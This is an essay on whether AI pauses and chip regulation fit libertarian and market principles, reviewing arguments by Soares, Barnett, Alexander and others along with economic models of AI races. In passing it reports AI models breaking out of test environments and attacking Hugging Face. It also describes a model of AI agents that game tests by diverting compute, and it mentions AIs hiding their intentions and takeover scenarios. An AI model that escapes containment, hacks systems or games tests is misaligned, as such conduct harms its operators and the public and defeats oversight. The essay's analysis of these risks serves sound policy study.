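Some libertarians would reject Soares's first step. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, held that people may use force only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct", because vague future threats could excuse any tyranny. One reader of Soares's post thought Rothbard would have counted extinction from AI as such a vague threat. The reader also pointed out that Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, had considered airplanes flying over houses, which is Soares's own example, and concluded that they violate no one's rights. The reader took this as a reason to doubt Rothbard's theory, because they thought any theory of rights should condemn creating a significant risk of killing everyone.

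A more practical objection is that officials would be punishing companies for harm that had not happened yet, and could use the same power against many activities that a free society should allow. Anyone who wanted to restrict his neighbor's liberty could invent an externality. Another commenter replied that it matters whether the person accused of causing harm admits it. A man who litters usually admits that his trash hurts wildlife and just doesn't want to pay, but a man whose critics say that his private life will make God send a hurricane denies it, and a court can agree with him. AI is closer to littering, since some of the people building it say that it could be catastrophic, though they disagree about how likely that is.

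Self-defense may be a better basis than theft for a free-market argument for restricting AI. One commenter imagined a neighbor who stacks dynamite against your wall, on his own property, and insists it is decorative. You could stop him before he lit the fuse. The commenter then imagined that the neighbor was building a homemade nuclear reactor, and that he meant no harm but greatly overestimated his own skill. A reasonable person could stop him too, unless he had published his precautions and a competent, skeptical board of inspectors had approved them. This requirement is quite like the independent testing that Amodei favors.

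The philosopher Robert Nozick worked through similar problems in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), probably the most influential defense of the minimal state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he allowed some violations of a person's rights without consent if the violator paid full compensation. Killing remains in effect forbidden, because nobody can compensate the dead. He also allowed the use of force to stop people whose recklessness creates a substantial danger. For activities that are only moderately risky, he added the unusual condition that those who forbid them must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages.

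Nozick, who died in 2002, was not writing about AI, but a libertarian might apply his scheme to a pause. If building frontier AI is reckless, a government may stop it. If the risk is moderate, the public might owe compensation to the people a pause disadvantages, and the money would flow in the opposite direction from Soares's payments. The companies keep their property in both cases.

People also dispute whether a pause is itself a harm. One commenter argued that it is not, because people may sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. An opponent of pausing answered that forcibly preventing AI companies from speeding up medicine is like holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. The two cases differ because the scientist chose to stop, while the surgeon wants to operate. A better defense of a pause is that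 nobody may save patients by endangering bystanders without their consent, so the argument again depends on how large the danger is.

Even if every libertarian accepted Soares's argument, it would justify only some of the restrictions that people want. One critic imagined AI systems that gradually became better than humans at everything, took all the jobs, and outbid people for land and energy without breaking a law. The critic thought a libertarian would have no grounds to object, because the humans had lost a fair competition. Other readers suggested giving everyone a property right in the future beforehand, but the critic expected that clever AI systems would soon talk people into selling. The free-market argument supports restricting companies that might kill people, but someone who wants to restrict AI mainly to protect jobs needs a different argument. A socialist would usually object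 both to risking people's lives and to taking their livelihoods.

### Wanting regulation because it slows things down

Another libertarian gave a simpler explanation in 2023 that didn't need a theory of theft. Many libertarians oppose regulation mainly because it makes research and business more expensive, which slows the technology and growth they value. But someone who expects a particular technology to kill everyone, perhaps within a decade, will want that technology to slow down. The writer counted on regulation only to give researchers time to solve the technical problem. He did not expect officials to understand AI, solve ethics or catch a dangerous system by testing it.

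It is therefore no answer to tell these libertarians that governments are clumsy, because they already think so. A critic would have to show that the danger is smaller than they believe, or that government involvement would make a good outcome less likely. The post includes a numerical example of the second kind, which another reader had supplied:

| | AI arrives in | Catastrophe | Somebody controls the AI | Good outcome |
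|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without government intervention | 10 years | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| With government intervention | 20 years | 80% | 20% | 5% |

In this example, intervention doubles the chance that somebody controls the AI, but there is then a 75 percent chance of an authoritarian dystopia and only a 25 percent chance of a good outcome. A libertarian who believed these numbers would oppose intervention even though it made extinction less likely. The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 75 percent, which reflects a fear of what a state might do with its new powers.

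A commenter added that a delay is not worth much unless researchers can use it. On this view, halting semiconductor production for a year in 2003 would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody had anything like a dangerous AI to study. The objection is stronger against early pauses than against one in late 2026, when researchers have models that have already broken out of their test environments.

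Free-market writers remain divided over restricting AI. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball opposes pauses and bans on AI development and rejects most regulation of how businesses and consumers use AI. He is also skeptical that AI poses an existential risk, which may explain much of his disagreement with Soares. People who share a view of property and markets can still disagree about a pause if they disagree about how likely humanity is to survive without one.

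Soares's argument shows that someone can consistently support strict AI restrictions and reject socialism. He starts from private property, treats recklessness as a violation of it, and never proposes public ownership of a company. His rule would apply equally to a government laboratory that endangered people without paying them. His estimate of the danger may be wrong, but that would not make his argument socialist.

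### Barnett's objection to the single exception

Many safety advocates put their position less carefully than Soares and describe AI as the one exception to their general enthusiasm for technology. A typical example is *We're not ready*, by Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky thinks scientific progress is good by default and people usually worry about it too much, but he calls AI "a big exception".

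In 2026 Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argued that this defense will become less and less believable. In simple models of economic growth, AI able to substitute for human labor would raise growth rates by a factor of ten or more. AI would then come to drive the vast majority of new technology and of improvements in living standards, so stopping it would be almost the same as stopping technology. Barnett compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most later inventions depended on it.

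A person who favors growth "except for AI" could end up excluding most of the economy. At 2 percent annual growth, an economy is about 1.2 times its original size after ten years. If AI raised growth to 20 percent, the economy would be about 6.2 times its original size, and roughly four-fifths of its output would depend on AI.

Barnett also denies that the risk is as exceptional as advocates believe. He argues that farming must have looked like the end of the world to hunter-gatherers, and for many it was, but the world went on after war, slavery and displacement wiped out whole cultures. He thinks digital minds will eventually do most of what is interesting and valuable, so treating human extinction as the end of everything may one day seem as narrow as mistaking one tribe for the whole world. Still, he expects humans and AI to live together peacefully, and says it would be a terrible tragedy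 if they did not.

Readers found this part hard to accept. One pointed out that the first farmers planted crops to feed their own children, and probably would not have done so if they had expected invaders to replace them. Barnett conceded that the farmers knew less about the trade they were making, but thought it had been a good one in hindsight. Another reader said that an AI that killed everybody would prove itself an unworthy successor, and that people should accept lower growth if that made such an outcome noticeably less likely. Someone who shares Barnett's view of digital minds has less reason to want a pause, whatever they think about ownership. Most people do not share that view, but the economic half of his argument does not depend on it.

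### How much growth a pause would cost

One commenter disputed the economic half. He wrote that even if basic AI intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year, because businesses would spend years adapting existing systems to new uses such as robots. He expected robots to take over at least 10 percent of manual labor by 2030, with or without a pause. He saw the remaining obstacles as ordinary engineering, such as deciding which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs.

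Barnett was very skeptical of the growth forecast and confident that robots would not replace 10 percent of current manual labor by 2030. He also argued that a pause would slow robotics, though less than language models. Most advocates, as he understands them, want to limit the supply of AI chips, which companies also need to train robots. He granted that a shortage of data holds robotics back more than a shortage of compute, but one of the main ways to get data is to simulate a robot's surroundings, which takes a lot of compute.

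Barnett's answer is strong against a general cap on the chip supply but weaker against a pause that forbids only training above a stated level, because companies could still use their chips to run existing models and train modest robots. The size of the exception therefore depends on how the proposal is worded. A rule against building more capable frontier systems would let today's AI keep spreading through the economy, and nobody knows how much growth that would produce. Growth forecasts vary enormously even without a pause. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a projection in which generative AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth of 1.5 percent, far less than a tenfold increase.

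### A larger cost is not a change of owner

If Barnett is right about growth, supporters of a pause could no longer present it as a small exception. They would have to say that they are willing to give up most of the growth of the next few decades for a lower chance of extinction. That may be a bad trade, but accepting it would not transfer any companies to the state. If governments had halted electricity in 1880, the owners of steam engines would have kept their engines and profits. Slow growth is also compatible with capitalism, as Japan has shown since the early 1990s.

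Soares's version of the argument is not open to the objection in the same way, because it does not treat AI as an exception. The rule that people must pay for the risks they impose on others applies equally whether AI accounts for 5 percent of growth or 95 percent. When someone in a 2026 online discussion complained that the reasons for slowing AI would justify regulating anything, a reader replied that he would regulate in this way any product whose designers say it has a significant chance of conquering us, and perhaps a few others. Few products meet that description, even if much of the economy comes to depend on those that do.

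Rapid growth would make it easier for developers to pay. Raising growth from 2 to 20 percent would add more than $5 trillion to American output in the first year, enough to cover the $4.8 trillion bill for a 1-in-1,000 risk. For a 10 percent risk, the same calculation gives about $480 trillion, or around ten years of the additional output, and for the reasons already given, that price is too low. The companies would also have to pay before they knew whether anyone would survive. The growth Barnett expects is therefore a good reason to accept a small risk from AI, but a much weaker reason to accept a large one.

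His objection does have a political consequence, because an agency that can halt the source of nearly all growth has more influence over the economy than one that certifies aircraft. Investors in every industry would try to guess its next decision, and companies would have a great deal to gain by lobbying it. Assets would stay in private hands, but one public body's decisions would affect the value of nearly all of them. A libertarian who supports a pause has to accept that, along with whatever loss of liberty its enforcement involves. Soares accepts it because he thinks the alternative is probably death, but someone who puts the risk at 0.38 percent could reasonably refuse.

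## The argument from the right that enforcing a pause leads to state control

Many opponents of a pause think that enforcing it would restrict liberty far more than its supporters admit. Critics on the right argue that a state cannot control AI without controlling chips, data centers and research, and that such powers tend to spread. They also charge that the worry about existential risk descends from communist ideas. That charge is easy to confuse with the argument about enforcement, but it is not about what a pause would do.

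### Andreessen on communist ancestry

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that concern about existential risk draws on ideas derived from communism. Under the heading "The Enemy", he describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralization against technology and life. He gives a dozen names for it, listing "existential risk" first, ahead of "sustainability", "stakeholder capitalism" and "risk management". He writes that the campaign rests on "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism, disastrous then and now".

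The word "many" leaves open whether existential risk is one of them. Andreessen explains the origin of only one item on his list, the precautionary principle, and says its inventors wanted to prevent the spread of civilian nuclear power. Communists are unlikely to have invented it for that reason, since the Soviet Union was building its own nuclear power stations. The current worry about AI comes mostly from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, neither of whom is a communist.

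The idea would not necessarily imply communism even if communists had thought of it first. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but satellite companies are not committed to central planning. Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases the Italian futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and lists him among its "patron saints". Marinetti later co-wrote the founding manifesto of Italian fascism, but that is not a reason to call techno-optimism fascist.

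Tracing the fear of AI to a communist would undermine it if people feared AI only because that communist had told them to. But supporters of a pause now give other reasons, such as OpenAI models breaking into Hugging Face.

In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) replied that risk management and technology ethics need not impede progress, because they help society decide which direction to take. Meyer shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for abundance but thought that ignoring these concerns would make progress terrifying and possibly fatal.

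Andreessen makes a better argument elsewhere in the manifesto, that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Londoño makes a similar case against the pause that Senator Sanders wants. Sanders had warned about new viruses that scientists made with the help of AI. Londoño answers that these viruses attack bacteria, including some that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, and might one day treat infections that drugs cannot. Londoño objects to losing such benefits and does not claim that a pause would lead to state control.

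### Barnett's path from a pause to a police state

Matthew Barnett, who compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880, had developed the enforcement argument three years earlier in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He was writing about open-ended restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, and he thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose them.

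Barnett argued that a short pause could easily become a long one. Governments would probably want proof of safety before lifting it, and nobody knew how to prove that an AI was not hiding its intentions. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so ending it could bring a sudden jump in what AI can do, and that jump would look more dangerous the longer governments waited. As a precedent, he cited Germany's 2011 halt to nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out.

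A long pause would have to hold everywhere. Barnett pointed out that governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens, because a small country can profit by undercutting the others. A country that broke a pause might gain far more than a tax haven does, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He concluded that a long pause would probably need a world government, and possibly wars against countries that refused to join.

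The cost of training is the most important part of the argument. Barnett used an estimate that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10^24 calculations to train. That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023, and its price had halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade.

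Better algorithms reduce the cost even faster. In computer vision, one estimate found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, with hardware prices halving every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost:

- after two years, about $90 million
- after ten years, about $6,000

Barnett stressed that the estimate for algorithms was very uncertain, and a pause would slow both trends. Their direction still matters more than the exact figures, because inspectors can watch a few organizations that spend $90 million on computing, but watching everyone with $6,000 would mean watching most of the population.

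Barnett thought that stopping new algorithms would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech, since they often come from small experiments and published papers. He quoted a vignette by Bostrom in which everyone has to wear a "freedom tag", a collar whose cameras and microphones constantly send recordings to the authorities. Barnett did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting anything like this. He said that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence came close to showing that it was.

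Another contributor to the same debate in 2023 thought a worldwide pause was unlikely, but argued that the institutions enforcing one would make permanent global tyranny more likely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. This argument is a serious problem for safety advocates because it rests on their own concern for the long-term future. Anyone who wants a pause for that reason has to compare the probability of such tyranny with that of losing control of AI.

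These arguments are much stronger against a pause of several decades than against one of two years. They do not apply to a disclosure law, and Barnett said that many forms of AI regulation might be desirable. But the worry about free speech does apply to some existing proposals, which would restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs.

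Barnett's argument is about state power and would apply whoever owned the companies. A government can run a police state while leaving companies in private hands, as General Pinochet's did in Chile, or own a large company without running a police state, as Norway's does with the oil producer Equinor. Barnett mentions communism only as an analogy. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, so he thinks habits formed under a harsh pause might also outlast it.

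### Thierer and Sacks on nationalization

Some critics do object to socialism in the sense of public ownership. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, attacks both outright nationalization of AI companies and a "soft" kind (equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships). He calls the possible results "AI socialism" and "state corporatism".

Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which products and methods will work, and that people find out through competition. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather address worries about AI through broad taxes or regulations that apply generally.

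David Sacks made a related argument on June 5, just after Senator Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of the largest AI companies. *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies* (Nusca, 2026) reports his warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. Many conservatives fear that a central bank digital currency would let the government monitor and control their spending. Sacks told them to worry even more about a "central government AI", because it would have greater power over information, decisions and behavior.

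Sacks blamed the proposal's popularity on how much the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had talked about job losses, and joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax". Later the same day, President Trump spoke warmly of a partnership that would let the public share in the companies' success. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the free-market think tank CEI, quotes Trump saying that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart". The Cato Institute also objected, in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026).

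All of these pieces criticize government ownership, and a pause does not give the government any shares. Trump's interest in a partnership also had little to do with safety, since he later dismissed the warnings about AI. To use the argument against a pause, a critic needs to explain why a government that could stop AI development would then take over the companies.

Thierer comes closest to explaining the link between a pause and state control. He lists calls for a global ban on AI development and calls for nationalization together as examples of extreme proposals. He also thinks every form of nationalization rests on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Supporters of a pause accept something similar, but many of them think frontier AI is too dangerous for anyone to build, including governments. That view does not imply public ownership, because a state laboratory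 would have to stop as well.

Sacks objects to public ownership mainly because he fears what the state could do with AI. That fear would remain if the companies stayed private but took orders from officials. A pause would also give officials some power over what the companies do, so Sacks's concern is more relevant to it than Thierer's point about competition.

### Plan A and its chip rules

The most detailed reply to the enforcement argument came in July 2026, in a defense of Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to control AI jointly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story about what governments should do, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an uncontrolled race ended in either an AI takeover or a dictatorship.

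Under Plan A, existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would continue to train AI systems and sell access to them, but would have to stay below a capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans while researchers used those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

Critics called the plan Orwellian and compared it to a global panopticon, a prison in which guards can see every inmate. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that none of them had tried to measure how bad the rules would be. The rules on AI chips are:

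- Factories that make the chips must register with the government and accept inspections.
- Customers that buy them must do the same, and need permission to resell them.
- Data centers that house them must register and pass inspections, which require strong protection against cyberattack.
- Either government must be able to stop the chips at any time, eventually through cryptographic software and until then through cruder switches.
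- Data centers that train AI must publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and let someone verify that they are running the code they claim to run.

These rules would not apply to an ordinary phone or laptop. Alexander notes that one advanced AI chip, the H100, costs about $40,000. Training a frontier model on linked ordinary devices instead would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, by the plan's estimate. The largest successful training run spread over many sites reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

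### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander separates two ways a rule can do harm. It can make something scarcer or more expensive, or its enforcement can expand the government's powers and drive people to evade it. The American ban on cocaine did both. People who enjoyed the drug could no longer buy it legally, and enforcement brought no-knock raids, street searches and powerful cartels. Alexander guesses that the direct effect on chips would be a price increase of a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power already falls by about 30 percent a year.

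To judge the indirect effects, Alexander compares Plan A with US regulation of potentially addictive medicines, such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies do too, and must protect their stock and record each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. As a psychiatrist, he finds the system extremely annoying because it produces paperwork, arguments with pharmacists and occasional crippling shortages. But it has not given the government much power over people who don't make or handle the drugs. He expects chips to be easier to regulate because they come from fewer factories, owned by bigger companies.

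The comparison is convincing for today's chip industry. But the Controlled Substances Act, the American law that covers Xanax, also covers cocaine. Enforcement is mostly paperwork when a few licensed companies make the drug, and much harsher when many hidden producers do. Training a frontier AI currently resembles making Xanax, because it takes an enormous data center that is hard to hide. If the cost of training falls as fast as Barnett expects, it will come to resemble producing cocaine.

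Alexander acknowledges this problem in *Introducing Plan A*, where he writes that no agreement could be checked once people could train a dangerous AI on hardware that a university can afford. Slowing the technology a little would require little sacrifice, but stopping it completely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. This is one reason he wants the agreement to achieve its aims within a few decades. He also expects treaties to decay. By the plan's calculations, a secret project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors had missed could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade.

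Barnett and Alexander therefore roughly agree that a fifty-year pause would threaten liberty. They disagree about whether governments, once they had the power to hold AI back, would let it advance on schedule. Plan A gives the governments a reason to do so, since both countries would gain from stronger AI, but an agreement cannot bind the leaders in office in 2038.

Inspections may also have to be more intrusive than Alexander expects. He describes the agreement as "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that each country would still have to trust the other's declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Much of the technology does not exist yet, as the project acknowledges. If the hardware proved unreliable, governments would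 probably accept more cheating or watch people more closely.

### The costs Alexander concedes

Alexander concedes that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th, ranked by how annoying regulation makes life for the people in them. These figures are guesses. A footnote gives his own estimate as 40th to 75th, a chip expert's as 20th to 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's as 60th to 97th. All three estimates imply a large increase, though the expert's has the industry lightly regulated now and Claude Fable's does not.

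Ordinary computers could face limits later. If production of phones and laptops seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or require the devices to use chips that cannot train AI. At current growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s. Alexander expects any tax on these devices to be temporary, because manufacturers could redesign the chips, and says nobody would need a license for a laptop.

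The clearest loss of freedom involves open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run on their own machines. After 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new ones. Alexander considers this a real loss, though he suspects such models may disappear anyway. A recent one cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that had spent $10 billion on one might not want to give it away.

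In exchange, Plan A would make companies publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough chips could build something comparable. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. Alexander is less confident of this. A government could also pass the ban, which concentrates power, without the publishing requirement that would spread it.

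Users of open-weight models care about the ban partly because of privacy. One critic of Plan A pointed out in an online discussion that a medium-sized company can run such a model on its own servers, where neither an AI company nor the government can easily read the conversations. Even people who never use one benefit from being able to switch. Plan A addresses privacy by saying that AI companies should not keep records of consumers' conversations. One of its authors also said that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban, so the ban seems more like an extra precaution than a necessity.

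Alexander's list of drawbacks omits Plan A's special economic zones. Economic growth could reach double or even triple digits, and the participating countries would confine the AI-assisted part of it to these zones, which all of them would monitor heavily. This is meant to stop one country from outgrowing the others and to catch anyone using the new technology to make weapons. It would extend government supervision from a few chip factories to the fastest-growing part of the economy, which makes controlled medicines a poor comparison. The zones are the best evidence in Plan A for the view that control of AI tends to spread.

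It is much weaker evidence of socialism. The companies would keep their owners and could sell their services inside the zones. The governments would decide how capable an AI may be and where some businesses may operate, but the chip rules would not let them set prices, choose products or collect the profits. Someone could argue that a government able to switch off every data center could demand those powers later. That is a reasonable fear about state power, but officials who aren't socialists might demand them too.

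### State control without a pause

Alexander also argues that an unrestrained race would end in state control anyway. If nobody loses control of AI, he expects one company to win the race and replace most human labor, which would give it an enormous share of the world's income and lead its government to respond. In *AI 2027*, the company and the government gradually merge through what Alexander calls semi-nationalization, and the leaders of both share the gains. He thinks the government might instead seize the company, or the company might overthrow the government.

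Dean Ball reaches a similar conclusion from the right. He opposes pauses, but in *Before Leviathan Wakes* he predicts that once the national-security agencies understand frontier AI, they will try to control it and keep it from the public. He thinks a recent conflict between Anthropic and the Department of War shows how this could happen. Many libertarians respond by playing down the risk of catastrophe, which he says will delay state control only briefly. Ball would rather give the state a narrow, clearly defined role now, with private institutions between officials and the AI companies.

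Events in 2026 give this view some support, though they happened without a pause. Alexander reports that the US government banned Claude Fable because people might use it for hacking or terrorism, then let Anthropic release it again only with extra safeguards. In January the Trump administration had required chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to certify how well those customers' own customers protect the chips from theft. Alexander says these rules were part of a plan to sell some chips to China. In June officials were discussing shares in AI companies.

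State control may therefore grow with or without a pause, which makes it a weaker reason to reject one. Whether a pause would reduce it is disputed. Alexander thinks Plan A would, because Congress would have a say, the public could see how companies train their models, and no single company or country could get far ahead. A critic replied that the governments carrying out any such plan would always gain by dropping the parts that limit their own power. One of the plan's authors answered that several governments sharing control, some of them democracies, would be much less bad than a single dictator.

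Neither outcome is what democratic socialists say they want. A race that ended in semi-nationalization would leave a few executives and officials in charge and let them share the profits, which is close to what Thierer calls state corporatism. Plan A would leave the companies in private hands under the supervision of two governments, one of them run by the Chinese Communist Party. A conservative could object strongly to that partnership without believing it would make the American economy socialist.

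## What economic models say about markets and dangerous AI

The left's argument about profit and the right's argument about enforcement both depend on guesses about what companies would do under different rules. Economists check such guesses by modeling what each company wants, what it can do and how its rivals would respond. They can then work out what goes wrong when private owners make the decisions, and the smallest change that would fix it. If a tax or a speed limit is enough, the model doesn't support the claim that safety requires a change of ownership.

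### AI agents that divert computing power

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes an economy in which every firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to a task that earns it a score the owner does not care about, such as passing a software test without making the software work. The owner knows what the agent wants but cannot enforce how it uses that capacity. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a disaster that destroys part of everybody's income becomes more likely. Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of one firm's AI harming another firm.

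The agent also values the firm's profit, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing. It stops diverting capacity when

m(X) × Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is what the agent gives up by diverting one more unit. Πₐ is the profit that unit would have earned in honest work, and m(X) is the share of income people expect to keep, given a chance of disaster that depends on total diversion, X. The right side is the extra score the agent gains, which shrinks as the amount already diverted, b, grows. The weight ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ sets how quickly the gain shrinks.

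Prices help restrain diversion through Πₐ. When agents divert more, firms have less useful computing for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. With honest computing scarcer and wages lower, each remaining unit of honest work earns more profit, which draws some capacity back to honest work. But diversion also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers m(X). Because a disaster would destroy most of the profit but leave the score unchanged, the added risk makes honest work less attractive to the agents.

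If the second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle in a good state or a bad one. In Pinter's illustration, a disaster destroys 99 percent of output and ψ is 0.023. Agents divert about 3 percent of capacity in the good state, where the chance of disaster is about 14 percent, and about 87 percent in the bad state, where disaster is almost certain. Honest work there earns about five times as much per unit, but people expect to keep only about 2 percent of the earnings, so agents have little reason to return to it. A third solution, at 35 percent, is unstable because small errors in what agents expect of one another would grow. If ψ were below about 0.017, no agent would divert anything.

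These values are only illustrative. To find plausible ones, Pinter asked four frontier AI models for estimates and collected twelve sets of answers. Every set produced a single equilibrium, in which agents diverted 1.0 to 6.6 percent of capacity and the chance of disaster was 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The disasters were also milder, leaving people with 80 to 90 percent of their income. These results are only weak evidence that the danger is small, because Pinter had asked the AI models directly how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk, and the calculation added very little to their answers. Two of the 36 alternative scenarios the AI models supplied had disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent.

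In the simplest version of the model, firms buy too much computing capacity because each ignores how its purchases affect wages and the shared risk. In one example, the best level is about 14 percent below the market level. But with two industries, extra capacity for making devices can leave software relatively scarce, which raises its price and draws software agents back to honest work. A charge on capacity in one industry then makes people better off, while a charge in the other makes them worse off. An equal charge on both helped in all 27 variants that Pinter tried.

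The government would not need to grow, because it would return the money from this charge to households. Moving a small amount of spending from computers to checking what the agents do would also help. The problem arises even though households own all the firms in the model and receive all the profits. Public ownership would not directly solve it either, because the planner Pinter imagines to find the best outcome can choose how much capacity to install but controls the agents no better than a private owner does.

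### Rivals that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of an AI race. Unlike Pinter's firms, its teams race one another, and they can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A final parameter, e, measures enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

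Suppose that there are two teams, that μ and e are both 1, and that neither team knows how capable anyone is. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point:

- its chance of winning rises by one point, and a win is worth s, the chance that the AI works, so it gains 0.01 × s
- it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra one-point risk of disaster, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5

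A team benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above 0.5, so both teams end up at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. For n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if that is negative, so five such teams would face an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity, e, would reduce the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

An agreement to take every precaution would benefit both teams by raising each one's chance of building an AI that works from 25 to 50 percent. But each could gain by cheating, so someone would have to enforce the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends their model with a pledge by developers to share very large profits. The pledge could reduce enmity by making defeat less damaging.

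The formula doesn't include ownership, so the teams could be companies, armies or public laboratories. A single team would have no reason to skimp on safety, whether shareholders or the state owned it. The model therefore supports a private monopoly as much as nationalization, and a socialist who used it to argue for nationalization would need another reason to reject a private monopoly.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because each would suffer from a rival's disaster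 anyway and may as well try to win.

Several remedies work in some versions of this model, including mergers, limits on resources and binding promises to go slowly. Limits on resources can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more computing power can do more safety work. An account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes another remedy, a government-sponsored project that puts safety first and encourages private competitors to be more cautious. This involves some public ownership, but only of one laboratory operating beside private ones.

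### A common speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much a binding rule could achieve. In the model, three laboratories race from the point at which AI automates AI engineering to the point at which it surpasses the best human scientists. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that the fastest race would take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

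| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A racing laboratory will delay another month only if doing so lowers its measure of accumulated danger by 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the market to a rival. Under a common rule, the laboratories arrive in the same order and count all of the danger, so the required reduction falls to 0.25 points.

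The common rule in the table maximizes the combined value of the three laboratories to their owners. It ignores consumers' benefits and everyone else's losses. On these assumptions, an almost complete halt to capability research is the most profitable choice for the industry, so a capitalist could favor it out of pure self-interest. But no owner could achieve it alone. If one laboratory slowed to the common pace and the other two were free to respond, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57 percent.

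The size of these effects depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan chose a value for how much laboratories fear losing to rivals that would make them race at the assumed speed, rather than measuring it. The model also leaves out any danger after the period ends. If the fastest race carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule would reduce that chance to about 4 percent, and the fear of losing the market would explain less than half of the difference on average.

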